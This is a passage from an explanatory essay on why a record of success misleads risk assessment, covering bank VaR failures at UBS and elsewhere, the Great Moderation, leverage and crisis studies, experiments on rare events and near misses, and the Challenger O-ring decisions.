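UBS had not had an exceedance since 1998. In the eight years from 1999 to 2006, an accurate 99% model would have produced about 20 exceedances, with about a one in 500 million chance of producing none. The clean record was therefore strong evidence that the model was wrong, but the model appeared to overstate risk, which the back-test does not penalise. The 16 exceedances in a single quarter were more than enough to put UBS in the red zone for the year.

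Lehman had three exceedances, the number an accurate model would have produced. It went bankrupt a year later, so even a good back-test during the turmoil did not show whether a bank would survive.

Besides the regime change, the banks' own risk reporting probably contributed to the exceedances. *Strategic under-reporting of bank risk* shows that banks under-report their trading risk when they are short of capital, especially when the whole financial system is under stress.

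### The AAA securities at UBS

UBS's largest losses came from securities that hardly affected its VaR. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) examined the bank's write-downs and confirmed the causes UBS had identified in its own inquiry. UBS had been packaging mortgage-backed securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), pools of debt in which investors hold claims of different rank. Junior claims bear the first losses. The most senior claims, called super senior, lose money only after the junior ones have been wiped out.

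Rating agencies gave the super senior claims their top grade, AAA, and banks thought them almost free of risk. The claims paid so little interest that they were hard to sell, so UBS kept about $50 billion of them. Its risk managers relied on the rating and treated the holdings as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to VaR. The holdings therefore disappeared from the main internal risk reports, and most business lines had no limit on how much of this debt they could hold. By mid-2008, UBS had written down $21.7 billion on these claims, about half of its $42.8 billion in total write-downs.

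The Commission explained that an AAA rating on a super senior claim does not mean the same as an AAA rating on a company's or government's bonds. When the housing market deteriorates, the junior claims beneath can quickly lose all their value, leaving the senior claim exposed to losses. Until then, its holder loses nothing whether the underlying mortgages are good or bad, so a clean record could not show whether the claim was safe.

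UBS had other evidence but made little use of it. Its internal auditors had told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could deteriorate in this way, but the Commission found no sign that anyone followed up. The bank's analysts published signs of trouble in the subprime market, although they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. The Commission concluded that nobody could have foreseen how fast the crisis would unfold, but noted that some competitors had begun to reduce their exposure to US housing in the third quarter of 2006.

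The bank's stress tests, which estimate losses in hypothetical bad conditions, relied on historical statistics too. UBS had considered harsher assumptions and rejected them as unrealistic. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news account of UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders, notes that both VaR and the stress tests rested on five years of relatively good growth. In mid-2007, a five-year window went back only to mid-2002, so it left out 1998, when UBS last recorded an exceedance. It covered almost exactly the period in which UBS had held a large portfolio of asset-backed securities. *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* recounts from the shareholder report that the bank set up that portfolio in late 2002 or early 2003, after its credit department had downgraded Japan.

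The low VaR also meant that UBS needed little capital against its market risk. Regulators required about 1.6 billion Swiss francs at the end of 2006, based on figures in the bank's annual report for 2007. The write-downs were more than twenty times as large. A lower capital requirement also allows a bank to take larger positions.

From January 2008, UBS excluded its illiquid US mortgage positions from VaR and back-tests, but its second-quarter report still recorded 11 more exceedances. UBS attributed them largely to an unprecedented narrowing of credit spreads and to assets no longer moving together as they had before. Credit spreads are the extra interest that borrowers pay over safe government debt, and they usually narrow when lenders become less worried, so the model performed poorly in a recovery as well as in a collapse.

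### Moves of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that its main hedge fund had lost 27% since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators reported that such a move should happen once in 100,000 years. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that it would be far rarer than that on a bell curve.

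A loss of at least two standard deviations should happen about once in 44 trading days. The expected wait is almost 14,000 years for five standard deviations, much longer than the age of the universe for eight, and about 1.3 × 10^135 years for 25. Dowd and colleagues compared the probability of a 25-standard-deviation loss on a given day to that of winning the UK National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row, and Viniar had described several such days.

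After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners blamed extraordinary bad luck, calling the losses a "10 sigma" (ten-standard-deviation) event. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb replies that such a loss is better evidence of a bad model than of bad luck, just as an absurd measurement of a table is better evidence about the ruler than about the table. Under a bell curve, a ten-standard-deviation loss has a daily probability of about 10^-23. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common alternative in which extremes are more frequent, the probability is about 1 in 5,000. Even someone who had thought the bell curve a million times more likely than the alternative should abandon it after one such day.

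Extreme losses are more common in real markets than on a bell curve, and how much this raises the probability of a 25-standard-deviation loss depends on the distribution. On the t-distribution just mentioned, such a loss should happen about once in 300 years, which is rare but not absurdly improbable. Dowd and colleagues accepted that real markets have more extreme losses but called this irrelevant, arguing that moving the decimal point by a hundred places would still leave the probability absurdly small.

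But several such days in a row would still be very improbable if each day were an independent draw. A change of regime explains them more naturally. If the fund's volatility had risen 25-fold, moves that large in either direction would occur on about one day in three. Goldman had estimated Viniar's standard deviations in a calmer market, so the number 25 mainly reflects how far conditions had moved since then.

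### The peso problem

Economists use the term "peso problem" for a sample that misleads because a rare but important event is missing from it. From 1954 to 1976, the Mexican government kept the exchange rate at 12.5 pesos to the dollar. In the last years of this peg, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits because savers feared a devaluation. As months passed without one, the savers seemed to keep making the same mistake. In August 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it soon lost more than a third of its value.

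Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a currency will lose 40% of its value. The expected loss is 2% a year, so deposits in that currency have to pay about two percentage points more than dollar deposits to be equally attractive. There is about a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a devaluation. An economist who studies only those ten years will find that savers expected a fall every year and were always wrong, while an investor will find an extra 2% a year with no losses and may decide that it carries no risk. The savers' forecasts were rational and the risk was real, but a sample without a devaluation contains no evidence of either.

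The same difficulty affects the early studies of VaR. Counting exceedances in a calm period cannot distinguish a bank that deliberately allows for a crisis from one that is bad at adding up its risks, because both have too few. The crisis showed that the US banks' high VaR before 2007 had not allowed for such conditions. O'Brien and Szerszen trace at least some of the earlier surplus to fee income, which has nothing to do with preparing for a crisis.

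The peso problem can also become an excuse, since anyone whose warnings have not come true for years can say that the disaster has not happened yet. Evidence from outside the sample makes the claim more credible. For the peso, that evidence could be how often other countries with fixed exchange rates and similar inflation had devalued. For a bank, it could be the quality of the mortgages behind its securities.

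### Did people misread VaR?

VaR's defenders argue that critics blamed it for failing at something it was never meant to do. By definition, a 99% VaR does not measure how bad the worst 1% of days can be, and a manager who treats it as the most the bank could lose has misunderstood it. *The Turner Review* (2009), the UK Financial Services Authority's report on the banking crisis, has a section headed "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". RiskMetrics Group (2009), a company that sold VaR models, replied that the regulator gave some wrong reasons for setting VaR aside, and that VaR should have a place wherever a short-term measure of risk is appropriate.

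The defence is right about the size of the losses, since even an accurate one-day VaR could not have shown how much a housing collapse would cost. But it does not explain why losses exceeded VaR so often, which was a failure at the task VaR was designed for. A 99% VaR is a forecast that losses will exceed it on 1% of days. At the five US banks, they exceeded it on between 2.7% and 10% of days during the crisis.

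Regulators, like careless managers, relied too heavily on VaR. They had made it the basis for the capital that banks needed to survive large losses. The law firm Travers Smith reports in *The Turner Review detailed assessment* that the review's position was that the industry should bear the burden of proving this use of VaR was still appropriate.

### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

In 2009 the Basel Committee introduced stressed VaR, which applies the price movements of a past 12-month period of severe stress to a bank's current holdings. Banks had to hold capital against this figure as well as against ordinary VaR. The Committee later decided to replace VaR in the main capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Banks have to calibrate expected shortfall to a period of stress too.

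Stressed VaR addresses the problem of a calm window by using data from an earlier crisis. In the two-regime example, a bank would calculate a stressed VaR of 9.3% instead of 2.33%, and the figure would not shrink as the crisis receded. Stressed VaR still assumes that the next crisis will be about as severe as the last. If volatility rose to 6% instead of 4%, losses would exceed the stressed VaR on about 6% of days.

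Expected shortfall reflects the size of extreme losses, which VaR ignores. Two portfolios that lose $41 million and $6 billion on their worst days can have the same VaR, but their expected shortfalls will differ. However, the data must include those worst days. In the two-regime example, expected shortfall calculated from calm years is 2.34%, almost identical to the VaR of 2.33%, while the average loss on the worst 2.5% of crisis days would be about 9.4%. Similarly, O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of the average loss on days beyond the 99% cut-off were reasonably close before the crisis and too low during it. Expected shortfall also needs more data than VaR to reach the same accuracy, because it depends on the few most extreme observations.

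Neither measure would necessarily have protected UBS. In 2006, the bank could only have taken its stress period from earlier years, when super senior CDOs had not yet suffered large losses. A calculation based on their AAA rating could still have treated them as adding almost no risk. To find the danger, UBS would have had to work out how many of the underlying mortgages could default before the losses used up the junior claims.

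## The Great Moderation: why it was calm and what the calm encouraged

The years of steady growth in UBS's data came at the end of a much longer calm. Bernanke (2004), then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, reported in his speech *The Great Moderation* that the variability of quarterly output growth had halved since the mid-1980s and the variability of inflation had fallen by about two thirds. The United States had gone through only two recessions since 1984, both mild, after four in the previous fifteen years. Whether this calm was a reason to expect more calm depended on its cause, which economists disagreed about.

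### A break in 1984

Economists took years to establish that volatility had fallen. Two Federal Reserve economists described the fall in an internal memo in 1990, and the first published studies came at the end of the decade. Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, used a model in which output growth switches between booms and recessions and can also change its behaviour permanently at some unknown date. The most probable date was the first quarter of 1984. After that, growth rates in booms and recessions were closer together, which mattered at least as much as any fall in the size of shocks. McConnell and Perez Quiros (2000), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, used different tests and found the same quarter. The variance of output growth was more than four times as high up to 1983 as it was afterwards.

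Even a regime change for the better can mislead people. McConnell and Perez Quiros tried a standard model for recognising recessions, which assumes that growth is equally variable throughout the period. It almost completely missed the 1990–91 recession, because the fall in output was small by the standards of earlier decades. When they let the variability change, the model found the recession easily. Like a VaR that is too low because it was estimated in a calm period, a recession model can fail when volatility changes, and one calibrated in a turbulent period can miss later trouble if conditions have become calmer.

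### Policy, structure or luck

Many economists credited better monetary policy for the calm. In the 1970s the Federal Reserve blamed inflation largely on unions, oil producers and other outside forces, and alternated between loosening and tightening policy. After 1979 it began to raise interest rates by more than inflation rose, which makes borrowing more expensive in real terms and keeps expectations of inflation from becoming self-fulfilling.

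Other explanations concerned the structure of the economy. McConnell and Perez Quiros traced the fall in volatility to the production of durable goods, such as cars, where the role of inventories had changed at about the same time. Computers had helped firms manage their inventories, so a drop in sales no longer had to cause a sharp cut in production. Bernanke's list of possible structural causes also included deeper and more sophisticated financial markets, which looked much less reassuring during the financial crisis four years later.

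The economy may also have been lucky, facing smaller shocks than before without having become any better at absorbing them.

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, estimated how much each explanation contributed. They fitted a small model of the US economy to 1960–1978 and again to 1984–2001. Each fit gave them the Federal Reserve's response to inflation and output, and the shocks that the model could not predict. They then combined one period's policy with the other's shocks and calculated how variable annual growth would have been.

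| Shocks from | Policy from | Standard deviation of annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1978 | 1960–1978 | 2.54% |
| 1960–1978 | 1984–2001 | 2.41% |
| 1984–2001 | 1960–1978 | 1.59% |
| 1984–2001 | 1984–2001 | 1.50% |

In the model, smaller shocks alone produce most of the calm, while better policy alone makes little difference. Across plausible versions of the model, Stock and Watson attributed 10–25% of the fall in variance to policy. An earlier version of the paper, Stock and Watson (2002), attributed 20–30% to policy, another 20–30% to smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices, and the remaining 40–60% to shocks that had become smaller for reasons they could not identify. Structural change did not fit the size and timing of the fall. Better inventory control could smooth production within a month or a quarter, but growth had become steadier from year to year.

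The unidentified part, which Stock and Watson called good luck, is whatever their model could not explain. Bernanke argued that some of it might be the result of good policy. Economists infer shocks from movements in prices and output that their models fail to predict, and policy can affect those movements. If firms trust the central bank to keep inflation low, they are less likely to raise their own prices when oil becomes more expensive, so the same jump in the oil price looks like a smaller shock. One of Stock and Watson's own results fits this argument. Changes in the oil price were nearly three times as variable after 1984 as before, yet output became steadier. Bernanke admitted that several of these effects were still largely theoretical and that the debate remained open.

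### Why the cause matters

A calm record supports trust only as far as people know what caused the calm and have reason to think the cause will last. Suppose a town beside a river has not flooded for thirty years. If a dam held the water back, engineers can inspect it, and the residents can expect protection for as long as it stands. But if it rained less than usual, there is nothing to inspect, and the dry years are weak evidence of what would happen in a wet one.

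Economists on both sides of the debate accepted this. Bernanke said that if luck was the main cause, there was no particular reason to expect the calm to continue. He was optimistic because he credited policy with much of the calm and was confident that central bankers would not forget the 1970s. A newspaper column, *The roots of stable expansion extend well beyond the Greenspan era*, described the structural explanation as more comforting, because the Federal Reserve can undo the stability it provides, while progress in private firms tends to last. Stock and Watson warned that the calm might be only a "hiatus". Their table shows the standard deviation returning to 2.41%, close to its old level, if large shocks return while policy stays good. Anyone who accepted their estimates in 2003 had little reason to rely on good policy to keep output steady.

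Lucas was far more confident in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, a presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2003. Lucas said the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved", and had been for decades. The evidence was half a century of US performance, not just since 1984. That is still a short record for such a rare event. If depressions came once in 50 years on average, there would be a 36% chance of 50 years without one. Lucas could also point to what economists had learned since the 1930s, so the claim did not rest on the clean record alone.

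The address also estimated how much people would gain if governments could remove all remaining ups and downs in consumption. The gain, as a share of consumption, is ½γσ², where γ measures how much people dislike risk and σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend. Between 1947 and 2001 σ was 3.2%, so with γ = 1 the gain is about 0.05% of consumption. But those years contain no depression. Adding a 2% yearly chance that consumption falls by 20% would roughly double σ², raising the estimate to about 0.1%, so Lucas's conclusion that the gain is tiny still holds. A larger problem, which Lucas acknowledged, is that such averages ignore how unevenly the losses fall and so can badly understate the harm from a downturn.

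When a writer for Time later asked whether this view had changed, Lucas suggested waiting until the recession or depression arrived. The recession of 2007–2009 was the worst since the 1930s. US output fell by about 4%, compared with more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Taken literally, the claim about depressions held up, but only with the help of an enormous rescue by governments and central banks.

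### How a calm changes behaviour

Thirty dry years may also lead developers to build on the flood plain and residents to let their insurance lapse. The next flood would then do more harm than the last, even if the water rose no higher. Bernanke listed lower spending on protection against inflation among the benefits of stability. People who cut that protection are more exposed if the stability ends. The argument from a clean record assumes that precautions stay steady, but a clean record gives people a reason to reduce them.

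In finance, such reactions can also make the bad event more likely, whereas building houses on a flood plain does not make the river rise. If lenders relax their standards because few borrowers have defaulted, they lend to more people who will default. Economists call this endogenous risk, meaning risk created by how people respond to the risk they perceive.

The economist Hyman Minsky made it the basis of a theory of financial crises. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) distinguishes three ways of carrying debt. Suppose a landlord borrows to buy a block of flats. In hedge finance, the rent covers the interest and the repayment of the loan. In speculative finance, it covers only the interest, so the landlord needs a new loan when the old one falls due. In Ponzi finance, the rent does not even cover the interest, and the landlord has to keep borrowing more or sell the building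 at a higher price.

Minsky held that long prosperity moves an economy away from hedge finance and towards speculative and Ponzi finance. This happens because landlords who borrowed heavily have made the most money, and their lenders have lost nothing. A small fall in property prices does little harm to an economy of hedge borrowers but can ruin one full of Ponzi borrowers. The theory explains why booms can end without an outside shock, but it doesn't predict when they will end.

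Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov found a similar effect in a mathematical model and called it the volatility paradox. When outside shocks become smaller, financial firms borrow more. A smaller loss is then enough to force them to sell assets, and their sales push prices down further. Low volatility can therefore raise the probability of a crisis across the financial system.

### How a lower VaR permits more debt

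Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin showed how banks' own risk management can lead them to borrow more after a calm period. Suppose a bank's rule is that its value at risk (VaR) must not exceed its equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. It has $10 billion of equity, and in ordinary markets its VaR is 5% of its assets. The rule lets it hold $200 billion of assets, of which it finances $190 billion with debt. After a calm period its VaR falls to 4% of assets, and it expands to the new limit of $250 billion. Then prices fall by 1% and volatility returns to normal.

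| Market | VaR as a share of assets | Equity | Assets the rule allows | Assets ÷ equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | $10 billion | $200 billion | 20 |
| Calm | 4% | $10 billion | $250 billion | 25 |
| After the 1% fall | 5% | $7.5 billion | $150 billion | 20 |

The bank's VaR is $10 billion in both the ordinary market and the calm one, so a manager who watches only VaR sees no change. But a 4% fall in asset values would now wipe out the bank's equity, while before the calm it would have taken a 5% fall.

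The 1% fall in prices leaves the bank with assets of $247.5 billion, which is $97.5 billion more than the rule now allows. It has to sell almost 40% of what it owns. If it had stayed at $200 billion throughout the calm, the same fall would have forced it to sell only $38 billion.

The rule is reasonable for one bank whose sales are too small to move the market, but when many banks follow it, they all have to sell at once. Their sales lower prices, which reduces their equity and raises measured volatility, and both effects force more sales. A VaR calculated from calm years doesn't capture this, because the banks were buying in those years.

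### Two centuries of crises

One crisis after one long calm is not enough to test these theories. A typical rich country has a banking crisis only about once every 37 years. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, therefore assembled stock market data for 60 countries and counted 259 banking crises over the same years. The data cover 211 years for the US and Britain, starting in 1800, and an average of 62 years per country.

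They measured each year's volatility as the standard deviation of twelve inflation-adjusted monthly returns. What counts as calm differs between countries and centuries, so they compared each year with that country's slowly moving trend. They estimated the trend from past data only, because people at the time could not have known what was coming. They then averaged deviations above and below the trend separately over the previous five years and tested whether either average predicted the start of a banking crisis, controlling for income, inflation, government debt and political institutions.

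The level of volatility did not predict crises. But for each percentage point by which volatility had stayed below its trend over the previous five years, the yearly probability of a crisis was about one percentage point higher. That is a large effect, since a crisis began in only about 2.9% of years in the average country. The effect was smaller over the previous year alone (0.64 points) and over the previous ten years (0.84). Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people need a few years of calm before they change their expectations, and that after a very long calm, low volatility becomes normal and no longer encourages them to take more risk.

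They also tested the steps between calm and crisis. Using data from the 1960s onwards for 37 countries, they found that lending rose above its trend after long periods of low volatility. Financial firms' assets also grew relative to their equity, as the bank's did in the example, even after allowing for the growth in lending. An earlier version of the study, *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016), found that the effect on crises was stronger where financial markets were more prominent and less regulated. Volatility had no effect on currency crises.

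When a random crisis year is compared with a random quiet year, the risk predicted from low volatility is higher for the crisis year 76% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. An indicator with that score might catch about 70% of crises while also raising the alarm in about 30% of quiet years. Since crises start in only about 3% of years, about one alarm in 15 would be followed by a crisis. A central bank could reasonably respond to such an alarm by looking more closely at lending, but it would have little reason to assume that a crisis was coming.

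The evidence has other weaknesses. The effect is absent before 1914, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. It also disappears in a sample of 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006, which Danielsson and colleagues attribute to the sample containing few crises. The test of financial firms' leverage has only 118 observations.

Crises also spread between countries, so the 259 are not independent. Danielsson and colleagues grouped them into 48 episodes and found that volatility in the preceding five years was on average about half a percentage point below trend, a result that is only just statistically significant. In their list, volatility was below trend before 27 episodes and above it before 21. Without six episodes in Argentina, Peru, Mexico and Indonesia, the average is slightly above trend. This comparison omits the quiet years and the other variables in the main analysis,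 so it does not refute the result, but it suggests that many episodes did not follow calm.

It is also unclear how well the study applies to the Great Moderation. Output and inflation became steadier, but stock markets in the sampled countries were on average more volatile in 1985–2006 than in any earlier period that Danielsson and colleagues compared. US share prices were unusually steady in the last years before the crisis, and low stock volatility did predict crises within the 1985–2006 period. But the study did not test whether steady GDP encourages risky lending.

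Lending may be more useful to watch. In a 2022 paper, Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen studied financial crises since the Second World War. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, a crisis followed within the next three years about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% in normal times. Someone who wants to know whether a calm has become dangerous can therefore check how people have responded to it, without waiting for volatility to rise.

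### Taking a risk or failing to see it

Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong used bank share prices in 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012 to test whether banks lent more in calm times because they thought the profits were worth a known risk of a crash. Shareholders who recognise that a crash has become more likely should pay less for the shares, so that their average return compensates them for the danger. Baron and Xiong found that when bank lending expanded, the risk of a crash in bank shares rose, but average returns over the next one to three years were lower than usual. After the largest expansions, the predicted return over three years was about 37% below that on safe assets. Shareholders had apparently failed to see the risk, or at least greatly underestimated it, rather than accepting it for a reward.

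Models of mortgage default failed for a related reason. Lenders commonly estimate the risk of a loan from facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the deposit. Suppose 5% of past borrowers with a score of 650 defaulted, and a loan officer had interviewed all the applicants and turned away those with a good score but an insecure job. The 5% would then be the default rate for people with that score whom a careful officer had approved.

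Now the lender starts selling its loans to investors, who see the borrower's score but know nothing about the borrower's job, so the lender no longer gains much by asking about it. More applicants with insecure jobs get loans, and the default rate among borrowers with a score of 650 rises, perhaps to 10%. Nobody has falsified a score, but the model still predicts 5%, which was the correct rate for the older loans it was based on.

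Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found this pattern in US subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, the interest rates they charged came to depend only on the facts they reported to investors. A default model estimated when loan sales were rare underpredicted defaults once sales became common. The errors were largest for borrowers whose unreported information mattered most.

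This is an example of the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that Lucas made in 1976. A statistical relationship may hold only while people have no reason to change their behaviour, and a new policy can give them one. In the mortgage market, investors' reliance on the model gave lenders such a reason. More years of data from before the change would have made the 5% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

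### Did the moderation end?

A long calm does not always lead to a crisis. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed?*, found that growth had become steadier in the other G7 economies as well as in the US, though the timing differed. Canada is one of them, but it is not among the 15 countries that Danielsson and colleagues list as having a banking crisis in 2007–2009. Canada's regulator generally limited a bank's total assets to 20 times its capital, however calm the markets were. Under such a limit, the bank in the earlier example could not have expanded from $200 billion to $250 billion. Canada also had fewer risky mortgages, so the limit may not be the only reason it avoided a crisis, but its experience suggests that precautions can stay in place through a long calm if they do not depend on measured volatility.

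The crisis probably did not end the moderation in output either. The blog post *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" in Hindsight* predicted that output and inflation would still be less volatile on average after 1984 than between 1960 and 1983. Perez Quiros, who had helped date the original break, later studied the question with María Dolores Gadea and Ana Gómez-Loscos. They found no evidence that the recession had ended the moderation. Output volatility remained low, although they associated this with weaker recoveries.

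The pandemic was a more severe test. US output fell by about 8% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by almost as much in the third. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, the highest rate in four decades, and had fallen to about 3% a year later. Stock and Watson had feared that very large shocks could return, and the outbreak was one. The quick fall in inflation fits Bernanke's belief that central banks would remember the 1970s, though supply problems were easing at the same time.

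The calm after 1984 was therefore real, and much of it seems to have survived the financial crisis, although growth did not settle down again until more than a year after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The mistake was to treat the calm as evidence that banks were safe. Steady GDP growth does not show how much debt a bank has taken on or how large a loss it could survive, and for part of the period it probably encouraged banks to borrow more. A lender that used the moderation to justify holding little capital could be right about the average volatility of output over the next twenty years and still fail in one bad quarter.

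## How success leads people to relax their checks

The retailer's supervisor gradually stopped reviewing refunds because none had ever been wrong. Banks that took on more debt during the Great Moderation reacted similarly to calm, though they also stood to profit. Psychologists have found the same tendency in people with only a few cents at stake.

### Learning the odds from experience

A precaution usually means accepting a small, certain loss to avoid a small chance of a large one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel several choices between gambles. In one, a student could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth two cents. On average, the gamble loses slightly more, 3.2 points.

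Half the students read the odds on a screen, and 36% of those who faced this problem chose the gamble. The other half saw two buttons with no description. They could click each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, then made one choice that counted. In this group, 72% chose the gamble.

Across all six problems, the median student who learned by clicking sampled 15 outcomes, about seven from each button. Someone who samples seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time. Of the 25 students who sampled the gamble described above, 12 saw the loss less often than its true rate. All 12 gambled, compared with six of the other 13. Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than early ones. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

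Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that small samples explain the effect, since people can hardly allow for a loss they have never seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that small samples are not the only cause. If they were, telling people the true odds should correct the mistake. But in experiments, people were told the odds and chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They tended to start with the certain loss, but came to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds.

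Success can encourage people to take risks even when it is plainly due to luck. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025), participants guessed the results of coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. Those who had guessed well so far made riskier bets.

### Near misses that look like successes

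People at NASA make a related mistake about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both much higher than the manager whose mission failed.

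In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also learned of earlier near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. These participants felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager can therefore know the correct failure rate and still act as if it were lower.

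When people record only whether a system failed, they can mistake a near miss that is strong evidence of danger for weak evidence of safety. Suppose a rocket seal suffers damage on 1% of flights if its design is sound and on 20% if it is faulty. With either design, one damaged seal in 20 destroys the rocket. An engineer who finds a damaged seal after a safe return should multiply the odds that the design is faulty by 20. A manager who hears only that the rocket came back will conclude that the design is very slightly more likely to be sound, because the chance of a safe return is 99.95% with a sound design and 99% with a faulty one.

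Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can lead people to take less risk.

### Automation that performs steadily

People may stop paying attention even if they have not decided to take more risk. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it alternated between the two every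 ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing what it had missed. Some of that automation was consistently poor, so the cause may have been its constant reliability more than its success. When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Complacency therefore seems most likely when people supervise a machine while doing other work, as the retailer's supervisor does.

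### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The most studied case of an organisation relaxing its standards is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed all seven people aboard. The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one a backup for the other, sealed each joint against hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch either ring.

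On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the main rings. This was the worst damage inspectors ever found on a main ring in that type of joint on a recovered booster, yet nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, NASA managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had flexed under pressure, but flights continued. As tests and flights revealed more damage, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable.

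The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. In *System Effects*, she explains how each decision made sense to the engineers at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. When damage exceeded what they had come to accept, they thought the circumstances were too unusual to recur. When damage appeared often enough, they began to see it as normal operation. Each safe return strengthened their belief that the seals were not a threat.

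Success was one of several causes. NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding, and safety reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information. NASA stopped flying to repair obviously dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but was less willing to stop for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle had so far survived.

The shuttle program had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger launched in air of about 36°F. Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F, but its managers withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections. The people who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the objections, and the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. No earlier shuttle had launched in such cold, so the record also did not cover those conditions.

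### A one in 100,000 chance of failure

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, lists answers ranging from about 1 in 100 from working engineers to 1 in 100,000 from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

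Some engineers were less pessimistic. The manufacturer's engineers put the probability of failure for the shuttle's main engines at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300. Managers again said 1 in 100,000.

The 24 safe missions could hardly settle the disagreement. Even if the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100, 24 safe missions in a row had a 79% chance of happening, and by the rule of three, the record was consistent with a failure rate as high as about 12%. There was more evidence from other solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights. Feynman thought that even special care probably couldn't reduce the rate to 1 in 1,000. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two had been lost in 135 missions. At the managers' rate, the chance of losing at least two was about one in a million.

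Officials had also treated damage to the O-rings as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a new bridge's beam cracks under its expected load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through. The designers had never meant the rings to erode, and nobody understood why the damage varied so much between flights.

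When cracks appeared in the shuttle engines' turbine blades, officials also proposed a looser standard. US aviation rules counted a cracked blade as a failure, but the officials wanted to count only a complete fracture. Under their definition, no engine had ever failed. Changing the definition of failure can therefore improve a record without any improvement in the machine.

Feynman compared relying on past successful flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. Vaughan disagreed that NASA was gambling. In a passage in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Threatening to punish people who knowingly gamble will not stop those who believe there is no danger. They are more likely to stop if they have agreed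 in advance how much damage would ground the shuttle, and if someone else has to approve any change to that limit.

NASA tightened its procedures after Challenger and flew 87 more missions safely before it lost Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for years, and NASA had come to accept this too. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam fatally damaged the wing. Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation and found much the same pattern as in Challenger. The two cases show that even a disaster may not keep standards high for long. They don't show how often relaxed standards lead to disaster, because investigators look hardest at organisations that have had one.

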